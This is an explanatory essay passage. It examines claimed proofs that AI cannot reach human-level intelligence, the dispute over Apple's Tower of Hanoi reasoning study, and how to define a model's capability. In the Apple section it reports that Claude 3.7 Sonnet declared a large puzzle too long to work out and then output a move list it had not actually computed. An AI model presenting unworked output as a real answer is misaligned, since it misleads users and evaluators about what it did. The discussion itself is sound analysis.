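These figures cannot test Xu and colleagues' theorem, because a model with a perfect score on a finite test could still be wrong on infinitely many other questions. Suzuki and colleagues study error rates, but their theorem does not predict the rate for any particular model. Testing Kalai and Vempala's bound would require a calibrated base model and knowing the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, but the models on this test have had further training and can abstain.

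The figures are most relevant to Kalai and colleagues' claim that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining. The Gemini 4 models support this claim, since they rarely give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers more often in that situation but still has the best net score. That score subtracts only one point for a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50 percent sure.

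## The claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

Some AI companies expect machine learning to produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can handle new problems of any kind as people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove mathematically that this is not feasible. Their theorem shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can learn *every* pattern an efficient program can generate. Human behaviour is only one such pattern, and the theorem does not show that this one is hard to learn.

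### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do. Dr. Ingenia only has to find a program that behaves roughly like that.

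The formal version, AI-by-Learning, represents each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits and each behaviour as a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation *s*. The learner receives a size limit K and can draw examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. It has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

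Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learner may also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success shrinks no faster than that.

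Suppose that *n* is 1,000 and that each situation allows two possible behaviours, one of them human-like. With both margins at 1/*n*, the learner meets the standard if one attempt in 1,000 yields a program that is right 50.1 percent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a low standard so that their result would also cover stricter ones.

### The reduction

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its inputs are a size limit *k* and a distribution of examples, each pairing a string of *n* bits with a one-bit answer. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program no longer than *k* always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true.

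Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, set K to *k*, and run the learner.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, report that a perfect program exists. Otherwise report that none does.

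If a perfect short program exists, the learner must sometimes find one that beats guessing. With a success rate of one in 1,000, for example, 10,000 attempts almost always include at least one success. If no short program beats guessing, none can pass the test except by chance, and testing on enough new examples makes that very unlikely.

Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which proves that it is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Hirahara's reduction uses randomness, so an efficient learner would give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but this is an assumption. It implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems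 in NP have no polynomial-time solution. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) still treated that conjecture as open.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable. They infer that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", and they call such systems "decoys". They extend this conclusion to substantial parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning. They also think engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and combine the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole. Van Rooij told the Dutch trade publication Computable that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible".

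Even for AI-by-Learning itself, the theorem does not establish how much time or other resources a learner needs at any particular *n*. The assumption about NP rules out polynomial growth, but it does not determine how long situations must be before the required resources become prohibitive.

### The limit on program size

In Hirahara's hard cases, the difficulty is in determining whether a program much shorter than the input can predict the answers. The right answer in these cases is the parity of certain bits of the input. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the examples. Writing down which bits count takes one bit for each bit of input, so a learner that may produce a program slightly longer than the input can predict the answers almost perfectly.

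Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory available for the program and note that an engineer can buy more. The cases their proof relies on become easy with slightly more memory. Current language models are also very different from these cases, since their weights take up far more storage than any prompt they accept.

Hirahara notes that even without the size limit on K, learning arbitrary efficient programs is infeasible under the assumptions that support modern cryptography. A learner that could pick up any efficient program from examples could also learn to break codes. So there are still good reasons to believe that no efficient method learns everything.

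### Every distribution, or the human one

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which appeared in 2026 in the journal that published the original proof. Guerzhoy points out that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time, and the learner has to succeed on every such distribution.

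The proof needs the second meaning, because step 1 of the reduction gives the learner Hirahara's artificial examples. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on those examples and so not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore establishes that every efficient learner fails on *some* distribution, but the conclusion about AGI requires the much stronger statement that every efficient learner fails on the *human* distribution.

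Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The problem is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, but many formulas are easy to decide. For example, a fast method always works when the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables. The hardness of satisfiability in general therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard.

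Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways, for example by supplying perfect data, but also made it harder by requiring the learner to handle every distribution. Because of that added requirement, the lower bound does not carry over to the real task.

Guerzhoy also discusses a possible defence, which he finds implied in the paper and in a comment by van Rooij. The proof uses only distributions that an efficient program can sample, rather than completely arbitrary ones. If human thinking is efficient, the theorem's range includes the human distribution. But that range also includes Hirahara's distributions and many others that look nothing like human behaviour. In a 2026 article on psychology and AI, van Rooij again presents the 2024 paper as having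 shown that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable.

### Photographs in place of behaviour

To show a problem with the argument, Guerzhoy replaces situations with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and human behaviours with the photographs' labels. The proof does not depend on what its strings represent, so the same reasoning would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal problem does not capture the claim, or the proof is flawed, or machines have learned an intractable task anyway.

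One could object that ImageNet is a single finite collection, whereas intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection because it covers images of any size. The task is to decide whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this by adding up the brightness values, and the rule is easy to learn. The substitution would make this task intractable as well.

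These examples show that the theorem about all distributions does not imply that a particular task is hard. They don't refute the theorem itself, which allows for any number of easy distributions.

The standard of success is also so low that, for actual human behaviour, a program can meet it without learning anything. Suppose behaviours are written replies of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. There are about 10³⁰¹ such strings, and nearly all are gibberish. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were human-like replies in a given situation, a random string would be human-like with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰¹. Consider a program that always replies "I don't know". If a person might say that in one situation in 1,000, the program beats chance by almost 0.001. This margin does not shrink as situations get longer, so the program meets the formal standard.

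Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard they set. That cannot be right if behaviours are represented in this way. A definition requiring a closer resemblance to people would exclude the program that always says "I don't know", but then someone would have to prove that human behaviour is hard to learn under that definition.

### What a repaired proof would need

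Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI can feasibly be learned, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. He sees two main barriers to repairing the proof.

The first difficulty is that "human-like" has no precise definition. A proof that learning human behaviour is NP-hard would have to translate a known hard problem into situations and behaviours that really occur among people, which requires a mathematical description of them. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for instance, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. Some distributions are probably unlearnable, such as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is very hard to reverse. But nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar in a way that matters.

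A defender might say that it does, because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, the task may become unnatural. For example, no person or machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so would hardly show that it falls short of human intelligence. The algorithms people carry out may also all be known ones, or close to them, and the training data could include code for those.

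The second barrier is *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others before it has seen enough data to decide. According to machine learning's "no free lunch" theorems, no learner is better than another across all possible problems, but the right bias can make a great difference on a particular kind of problem. The first networks to do well on ImageNet were convolutional, meaning they search every part of an image for the same small features. This suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them.

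Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behaviour. In the extreme case, a "learner" could have that program built in and succeed by ignoring its data and outputting the program, provided it fits within K. An efficient learner therefore exists for any single distribution that some program can handle, even if nobody knows how to find it. A useful theorem about human behaviour would have to restrict what the learner's designers may know in advance. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover a suitable bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they cannot.

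Some theorists study when learning is hard for particular distributions. Hirahara and Nanashima characterise the distributions of sequences for which an efficient program can learn to predict what comes next. The criterion is roughly whether an efficient program can compress the sequence by predicting each part from the parts before it. A separate question is whether it is hard to find short programs for typical data, and not just in the worst case. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, also by Hirahara and Nanashima, links a version of this question to whether problems in NP are hard on average. Neither result shows that human behaviour is hard to learn, but both are closer to the kind of theorem the argument needs.

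### The aims for cognitive science

Besides refuting predictions about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues want psychologists to stop treating AI systems as models of the mind and instead use the theory of computation to develop explanations. They reject what they call *makeism*, the view that building a mind would be enough to explain it. In some versions, building a mind is also necessary to explain it.

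Part of their case does not depend on the theorem. Many algorithms can sort a list, and each can run on different physical equipment, so a person and a machine can produce the same sorted list without using the same method. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, reports a similar comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. This is a good reason not to infer how people think from a model that imitates their answers, even if the imitation is perfect.

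Their alternative is to describe a mental ability as a computational problem and ask whether any efficient method could solve it. If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, it probably needs revision, and revising it may show that people solve only a restricted version of the problem. Patricia Rich, with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, applied the same approach to cognitive science itself by analysing the task of inferring mental processes from observed behaviour.

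Other researchers think learning systems can contribute to theory. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that researchers can understand cognition more completely by using models that learn and experiments that reflect more of the variety of real life. The two approaches are compatible if researchers use a model's success to form hypotheses and test separately whether people work the same way.

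Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something can be possible in principle but not feasible. Their theorem is a sound argument against expecting AGI simply because some general method can learn any pattern given enough examples. To succeed, a learner has to be suited to the structure of human behaviour.

### The argument from evolution

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments by the computational limit they invoke and adds a challenge based on human origins. Suppose that a purely physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then, Guerzhoy argues, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is more reasonable than believing in such an event, so anyone who believes the mind is physical should not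 simply assume P ≠ NP when arguing that human-level language is out of reach.

The argument leaves out a third possibility, which rests on the same point as Guerzhoy's objection to the original proof. NP-hardness concerns all cases of a problem, and evolution dealt with only one. Producing language users could be intractable in general but feasible under the conditions on Earth, and then P ≠ NP could still be true without evolution having needed extraordinary luck. This does not repair the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, however, because the case that engineers face might be feasible too.

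Evolution also had a different task from Dr. Ingenia's. It had no humans to copy, so it did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and it did not have to match a distribution fixed in advance. Many other kinds of language user might have evolved instead. AI-by-Learning could therefore be intractable even if evolution was not. Guerzhoy's argument works better against the broader claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that *creating* systems with human-level cognition is intractable.

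An unlikely event is also easier to accept than Guerzhoy suggests. He himself mentions a selection effect, which is that only a planet where language users appeared has anyone to ask how they got there. If the chance of their appearing were one in 10³⁰ per planet and the universe contained 10⁴⁰ suitable planets, we should expect them to have appeared on about ten billion planets. And if evolution was not lucky, it still took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so a process can be efficient in the theoretical sense but far too slow for a company or a laboratory.

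Children provide a more direct test. Within a few years they learn to behave like the people around them, and they do so too often for luck to explain it. If human thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, and if growing up uses efficient computation, then an efficient learner for human behaviour already exists. But children have more to learn from than Dr. Ingenia's list of examples, because they act on the world and receive responses. Most importantly, they start with a brain shaped by evolution, which is a very strong inductive bias. Engineers would need to find some other starting point that works, and nobody has proved how hard that is.

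## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: when a failed test counts as a missing capability

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models could solve small versions of four puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. Some commentators took this as evidence that the models cannot really reason. Others blamed the test, which required very long answers and may have included puzzles with no solution. Unlike a theorem, a test covers only the models and prompts researchers tried, and a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability they want to measure.

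### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tasks that they could make harder without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles and wrote a program to check every move:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | At 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
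| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides, using one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | At about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly in proportion to *n* | By 30 blocks |

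The study focused on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues compared two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer more directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

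On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

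In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued more broadly that if a billion-dollar system cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi, models like Claude or o3 have only a remote chance of reaching AGI. He pointed out that a computer program solved the puzzle in 1957 and that first-semester students routinely write such programs.

### Long answers and small mistakes

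Every extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the length of the solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that writing down one move takes about ten tokens. The table below uses that estimate, and its last column shows how often a model would get the whole list right if it had a 99.5 percent chance of getting each move right:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
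|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

With 13 disks, the list of moves takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Failures on puzzles with 13 or more disks therefore show nothing about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues left those puzzles out when they revised their paper.

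The token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and the corrected version accepts that most models failed long before they reached the token limit. It suggests instead that the models chose to stop early.

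Some evidence for this comes from larger puzzles. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, repeated part of the experiment. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025), he reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working them out. This would account for both the failures and the shorter chains of thought. A program that checks only the list of moves cannot distinguish such an answer from a failed attempt to work through the puzzle.

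The last column of the table suggests another explanation. A model that is equally reliable at every move would still seem to collapse as disks are added, because the number of moves grows so fast. A steep drop therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general method. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results. According to Marcus, Claude solved seven disks less than 80 percent of the time and almost never solved eight. If it solved seven disks 75 percent of the time, a constant error rate would predict about 56 percent for eight. Either Claude made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle or it approached that puzzle differently.

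*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. The puzzle always had ten disks, but the prompt asked only for the first *c* moves. The disks also had random labels, so a memorised solution was no help. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the cause is not a failure of reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning includes carrying out a procedure reliably could agree that small errors accumulate and still call the collapse a failure of reasoning.

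Shojaee and colleagues responded to the point about random errors with another experiment. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, according to its probability, but at a setting called temperature zero they always choose the most probable token. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed on eight disks, whereas with random choices it had solved them 18.2 percent of the time and collapsed at nine. On Blocks World, it failed with four blocks at temperature zero but succeeded 44.1 percent of the time with random choices. Randomness in choosing tokens therefore did not cause the failures. However, the most probable token can also be wrong, so the experiment does not rule out an accumulation of small mistakes.

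Shojaee and colleagues also noted that the first wrong move usually comes early. With eight disks it came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of 1,023. This is good evidence that the models did not simply run out of space for their output. But occasional random mistakes would produce the same pattern. A model that makes one mistake in every 100 moves will, on average, make its first around move 100, however long the full solution is.

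### Puzzles with no solution

River Crossing had a different problem, which was that some of its puzzles could not be solved. A boat with two seats can take at most three pairs across without breaking the rules, and a boat with three seats can take at most five. With four seats, any number of pairs can cross. Apple's paper stated that the boat had three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and its tests went beyond five pairs. Lawsen and Chan both objected that models had scored zero for failing to solve these impossible puzzles.

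A commenter on Chan's post found a passage in Apple's appendix that seemed to limit the three-seat boat to puzzles with at most five pairs. Chan agreed that Apple might have used a larger boat for the others, in which case those puzzles were solvable and the error was in the paper's description of them. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs, on the grounds that a four-seat boat makes them a different kind of problem. It does not specify which boat the original tests used.

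Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards anyway. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so those failures cannot be due to an impossible task or a long answer. Small mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, since a model that got 99.5 percent of moves right would complete all 11 about 95 percent of the time. The difficulty is more likely to be in the search, because River Crossing requires trying out moves and rejecting those that don't lead to a solution, whereas a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

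Apple's paper includes an example of Claude failing with only two actor-agent pairs. Claude wrongly rejects several legal moves as breaking the rule about agents. It then accepts a move that leaves the first actor with the second agent but not the first agent, and declares the solution correct. This clear mistake in applying a rule is stronger evidence for Apple's view than the failures on long lists.

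Chan found another result that supports Apple's position. Models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used one of its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of describing actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their written reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they had memorised the solution.

Lawsen also quotes a Blocks World prompt that asked for the *shortest* solution, although Apple's program accepted any correct one. A suitable algorithm can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder task than the one Apple scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

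### The rebuttal that began as a joke

Lawsen's comment spread widely as a serious refutation of Apple's paper. The AI model Claude Opus had written most of it and was originally listed as an author. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Lawsen later explained that the comment was a joke full of errors. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) reproduces part of the explanation, which calls the comment "intended as obvious satire". Lawsen was dismayed to learn that researchers often have to review serious submissions of similar quality.

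In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used this admission against people who were still citing the comment. But an argument's soundness doesn't depend on why someone wrote it. Lawsen acknowledged that the first calculation of the token limit was wrong, but the point about three-seat boats was correct, and other researchers soon built a new experiment on it.

### A replication with shorter tasks

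Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt described the position the previous moves had reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more.

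This is strong evidence that the length limit on a single answer was not the only problem. It does not rule out accumulating mistakes as a cause, because a successful attempt still needed a long series of correct moves.

They also let two copies of the model take turns, with a shared record of the moves. This worked worse, and the pair had trouble with as few as four disks. In most failed attempts, the copies made only legal moves but had no effective plan, and went back and forth between the same positions.

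Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles and got very different results. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with two-seat boats, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. That failure was therefore a weakness of particular models, not a limit on all reasoning models.

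The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 moves. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout. This method doesn't work with three seats, because two pairs don't fit in the boat. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs, which Apple had used to measure difficulty, was therefore a poor guide to it.

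### Whether to test the model with its tools

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and acknowledges running too few trials for firm conclusions. Still, the models' success is unsurprising, since the internet contains many copies of the program.

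Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had done something like the reverse. They put an algorithm in the prompt and asked the model to carry it out, but accuracy barely changed. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the model only had to follow the steps, and took the failure as a sign that its process was not logical. Chan argues that the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and had trouble only with carrying it out by hand hundreds of times. Mirzadeh and Chan both locate the problem in execution but disagree about whether failing at it means failing to reason.

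For Checker Jumping, following the steps was harder than Mirzadeh's description suggests. Apple's algorithm for that puzzle tries possible moves one after another and goes back when it reaches a dead end, so a model that followed it would still have to do the whole search.

Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when products such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter. He adds that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake himself and would write a program instead. In his view, knowing when to do that is part of general intelligence. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who is interested only in whether language models are useful now, not in whether they lead to AGI. A test of that usefulness leaves out much of the product if it excludes tools.

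In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers that Apple wanted to find out how models explore possible solutions unaided. He argues that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. A model that retrieves a well-known program may lack that understanding, and retrieval will help less with a new problem. Shojaee and colleagues make the same comparison in their revised paper. They also doubt that a model could write complex code if it cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

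The last argument is weak because writing a program and executing it by hand are different skills. People routinely write programs that perform millions of steps they couldn't carry out by hand. The exam comparison is stronger, but it supports a conclusion only about the unaided model. As with the proofs about Turing-completeness, the result depends on whether the software around the model counts as part of the system.

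Marcus also applies a second standard. When others pointed out that people make mistakes with eight disks too, he replied that we build computers to do repetitive calculations without error and should expect the same of AGI. By that standard, a system that reliably gets the right answer with a code interpreter should pass. Marcus accepts that models can sometimes solve the puzzles this way, and he sees it as support for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which he has long recommended. He still objects that they don't yet do so reliably and across many kinds of problem. Apple's experiment cannot test that objection, because the models had no tools.

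### Results from 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results followed the same general pattern as Apple's. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50 percent, and longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

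An abrupt fall in a model's success on the Tower of Hanoi does not show that it is pattern matching, although Utsho and colleagues expected a model with a real algorithm to get worse gradually. Their own formula gives the chance of success as the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. By that formula, halving a model's error rate lets it solve about one more disk with the same success. A model that made a thousand times fewer mistakes would gain only about ten disks and then collapse just as abruptly. A newer model's collapse is therefore weak evidence of how it works. The number of disks at which it collapses is more informative, and that number may be different for models released since that study.

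A fairer test of tools would use problems with no ready-made solution. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tool use is informative on such problems. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used randomly generated formulas, which are extremely unlikely to appear in any training data. Each formula is a list of terms, and its output shows whether an odd or even number of those terms are true. The model receives the first *g* terms and a set of examples, and has to find the next term. It must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example, remove that contribution and work out which term explains the rest.

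Without tools, models became much worse at finding the next term as *g* grew, and smaller models collapsed sooner than leading ones. The models always received the correct earlier terms, so the decline did not come from errors carried over from previous steps, though errors could still build up within a step. Koplow and colleagues did not see the same collapse when models could write and run code, even in small models.

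This weakens the objection that models with tools merely retrieve known answers. The models had to apply code to formulas they had almost certainly never seen, although they may have known the general methods from training. The result also supports a narrow version of Apple's finding, that models without tools become unreliable when a task requires a long calculation. It does not support the stronger claim that AI systems built on these models must fail at such tasks.

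## Which definition should decide, and how to test a result's dependence on it

Apple's researchers and their critics agreed on most of what the models had done with the Tower of Hanoi, but disagreed about whether the models lacked an ability because they wanted to judge different systems by different standards. Some people think the definition closest to the system in use should decide such disputes, others favour an idealised definition, and others think no single definition can settle them.

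### Judging the system in use

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system for a job needs to know what that system can do with its tools and memory. A theorem about one component may not establish that. Web Directions recommends asking four questions about any proof that AI cannot do something: what it models, what it assumes, whether the systems people run meet those assumptions, and whether its author rejects the sweeping interpretation. In every example Web Directions examined, the running systems did not meet the assumptions and the author had said so.

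Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) gives another reason to look beyond the model. Even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create it *using* the model. Anyone worried about malware should care whether people can create it with the model at least as much as whether the model can create it itself.

But there is rarely just one system in use. The same weights may run in a chat window, a coding tool and a company's own software, all of which change often. We can infer little about next year's product from a verdict on this month's, and people usually turn to impossibility proofs to learn about systems that don't exist yet.

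The proof is worth checking, even though Web Directions also advises against asking whether it is correct, because it "almost certainly is". One of Web Directions' own examples is the flawed theorem by Sikka and Sikka.

### Judging an idealised system

The best argument for idealised definitions is that they can reveal limits no engineer will remove. The halting result, for example, covers even computers that nobody has designed yet, provided a Turing machine can simulate them.

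This argument works only if the idealisation makes the system stronger, as unlimited memory does, or the task easier, so each idealisation needs its own check. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task harder by requiring their learner to handle every distribution, and their theorem therefore does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

A worst-case standard also cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one when the range of tasks is so broad that every system fails. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that adding a single task designed to defeat a system can lower its worst-case score to its score on that task.

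### Making every claim name its own definition

Majumdar proposes instead that nobody should call a system generally intelligent without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined.

One of Majumdar's theorems states that a system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system then passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. Less extreme changes can have the same effect. A model that gets 95 percent of text questions and 60 percent of picture questions right scores 91.5 percent when nine in ten questions are text, and 63.5 percent when nine in ten are pictures, so with a pass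 mark between those scores it would pass only the first test.

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI, but the theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a system may fail on 5 percent of tasks and currently fails on 1 percent. Replacing 2 percent of the tasks with ones it cannot do raises its failure rate to about 3 percent, so it still qualifies. It would lose its status only if more than about 4 percent of the tasks were replaced this way.

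According to another of Majumdar's results, no program can certify without error which systems are AGI. Like the halting result, this concerns one program that must judge every case, so it does not rule out certifying a particular system. If there are finitely many tasks and the budget limits the length of every run, trying every task would in principle settle whether a system is AGI.

The choice of definition has to come from the question someone wants to answer, because a claim can state its definition clearly and still be irrelevant to that question. Karpowicz defines hallucination explicitly, yet the definition counts some true answers as hallucinations. A company could also name a set of tasks that its product happens to do well. A hospital buying diagnostic software should ask how that software performs on patients like its own. A theorist who wants to know whether any future program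 could check all other programs needs an idealised definition, because the question covers programs that nobody has written.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose a *conditional* account of capability, in which a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. Testing such a claim requires a set of cases and a rule for what counts as success, both suited to the ability. In their example, someone claims to recognise forged Ming vases. Testing this person on vases from the Yuan dynasty is useful only if the two kinds are similar enough.

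The experimenter also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its architecture and weights, and treat the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and any surrounding software as conditions of the test. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, which researchers should choose for its usefulness. The dispute about tools in the Apple experiment is partly about where to draw this boundary.

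On the conditional account, a failure is evidence against a capability only if the model was really attempting the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that nine disks needed too many moves and then gave a list it had not worked out, so its wrong answer was poor evidence about what it could have done. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording. Likewise, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

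Such excuses need limits, or no failure would ever count as evidence of inability. If a model keeps failing after experimenters have tried clear instructions, different formats and enough space to work, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the capability.

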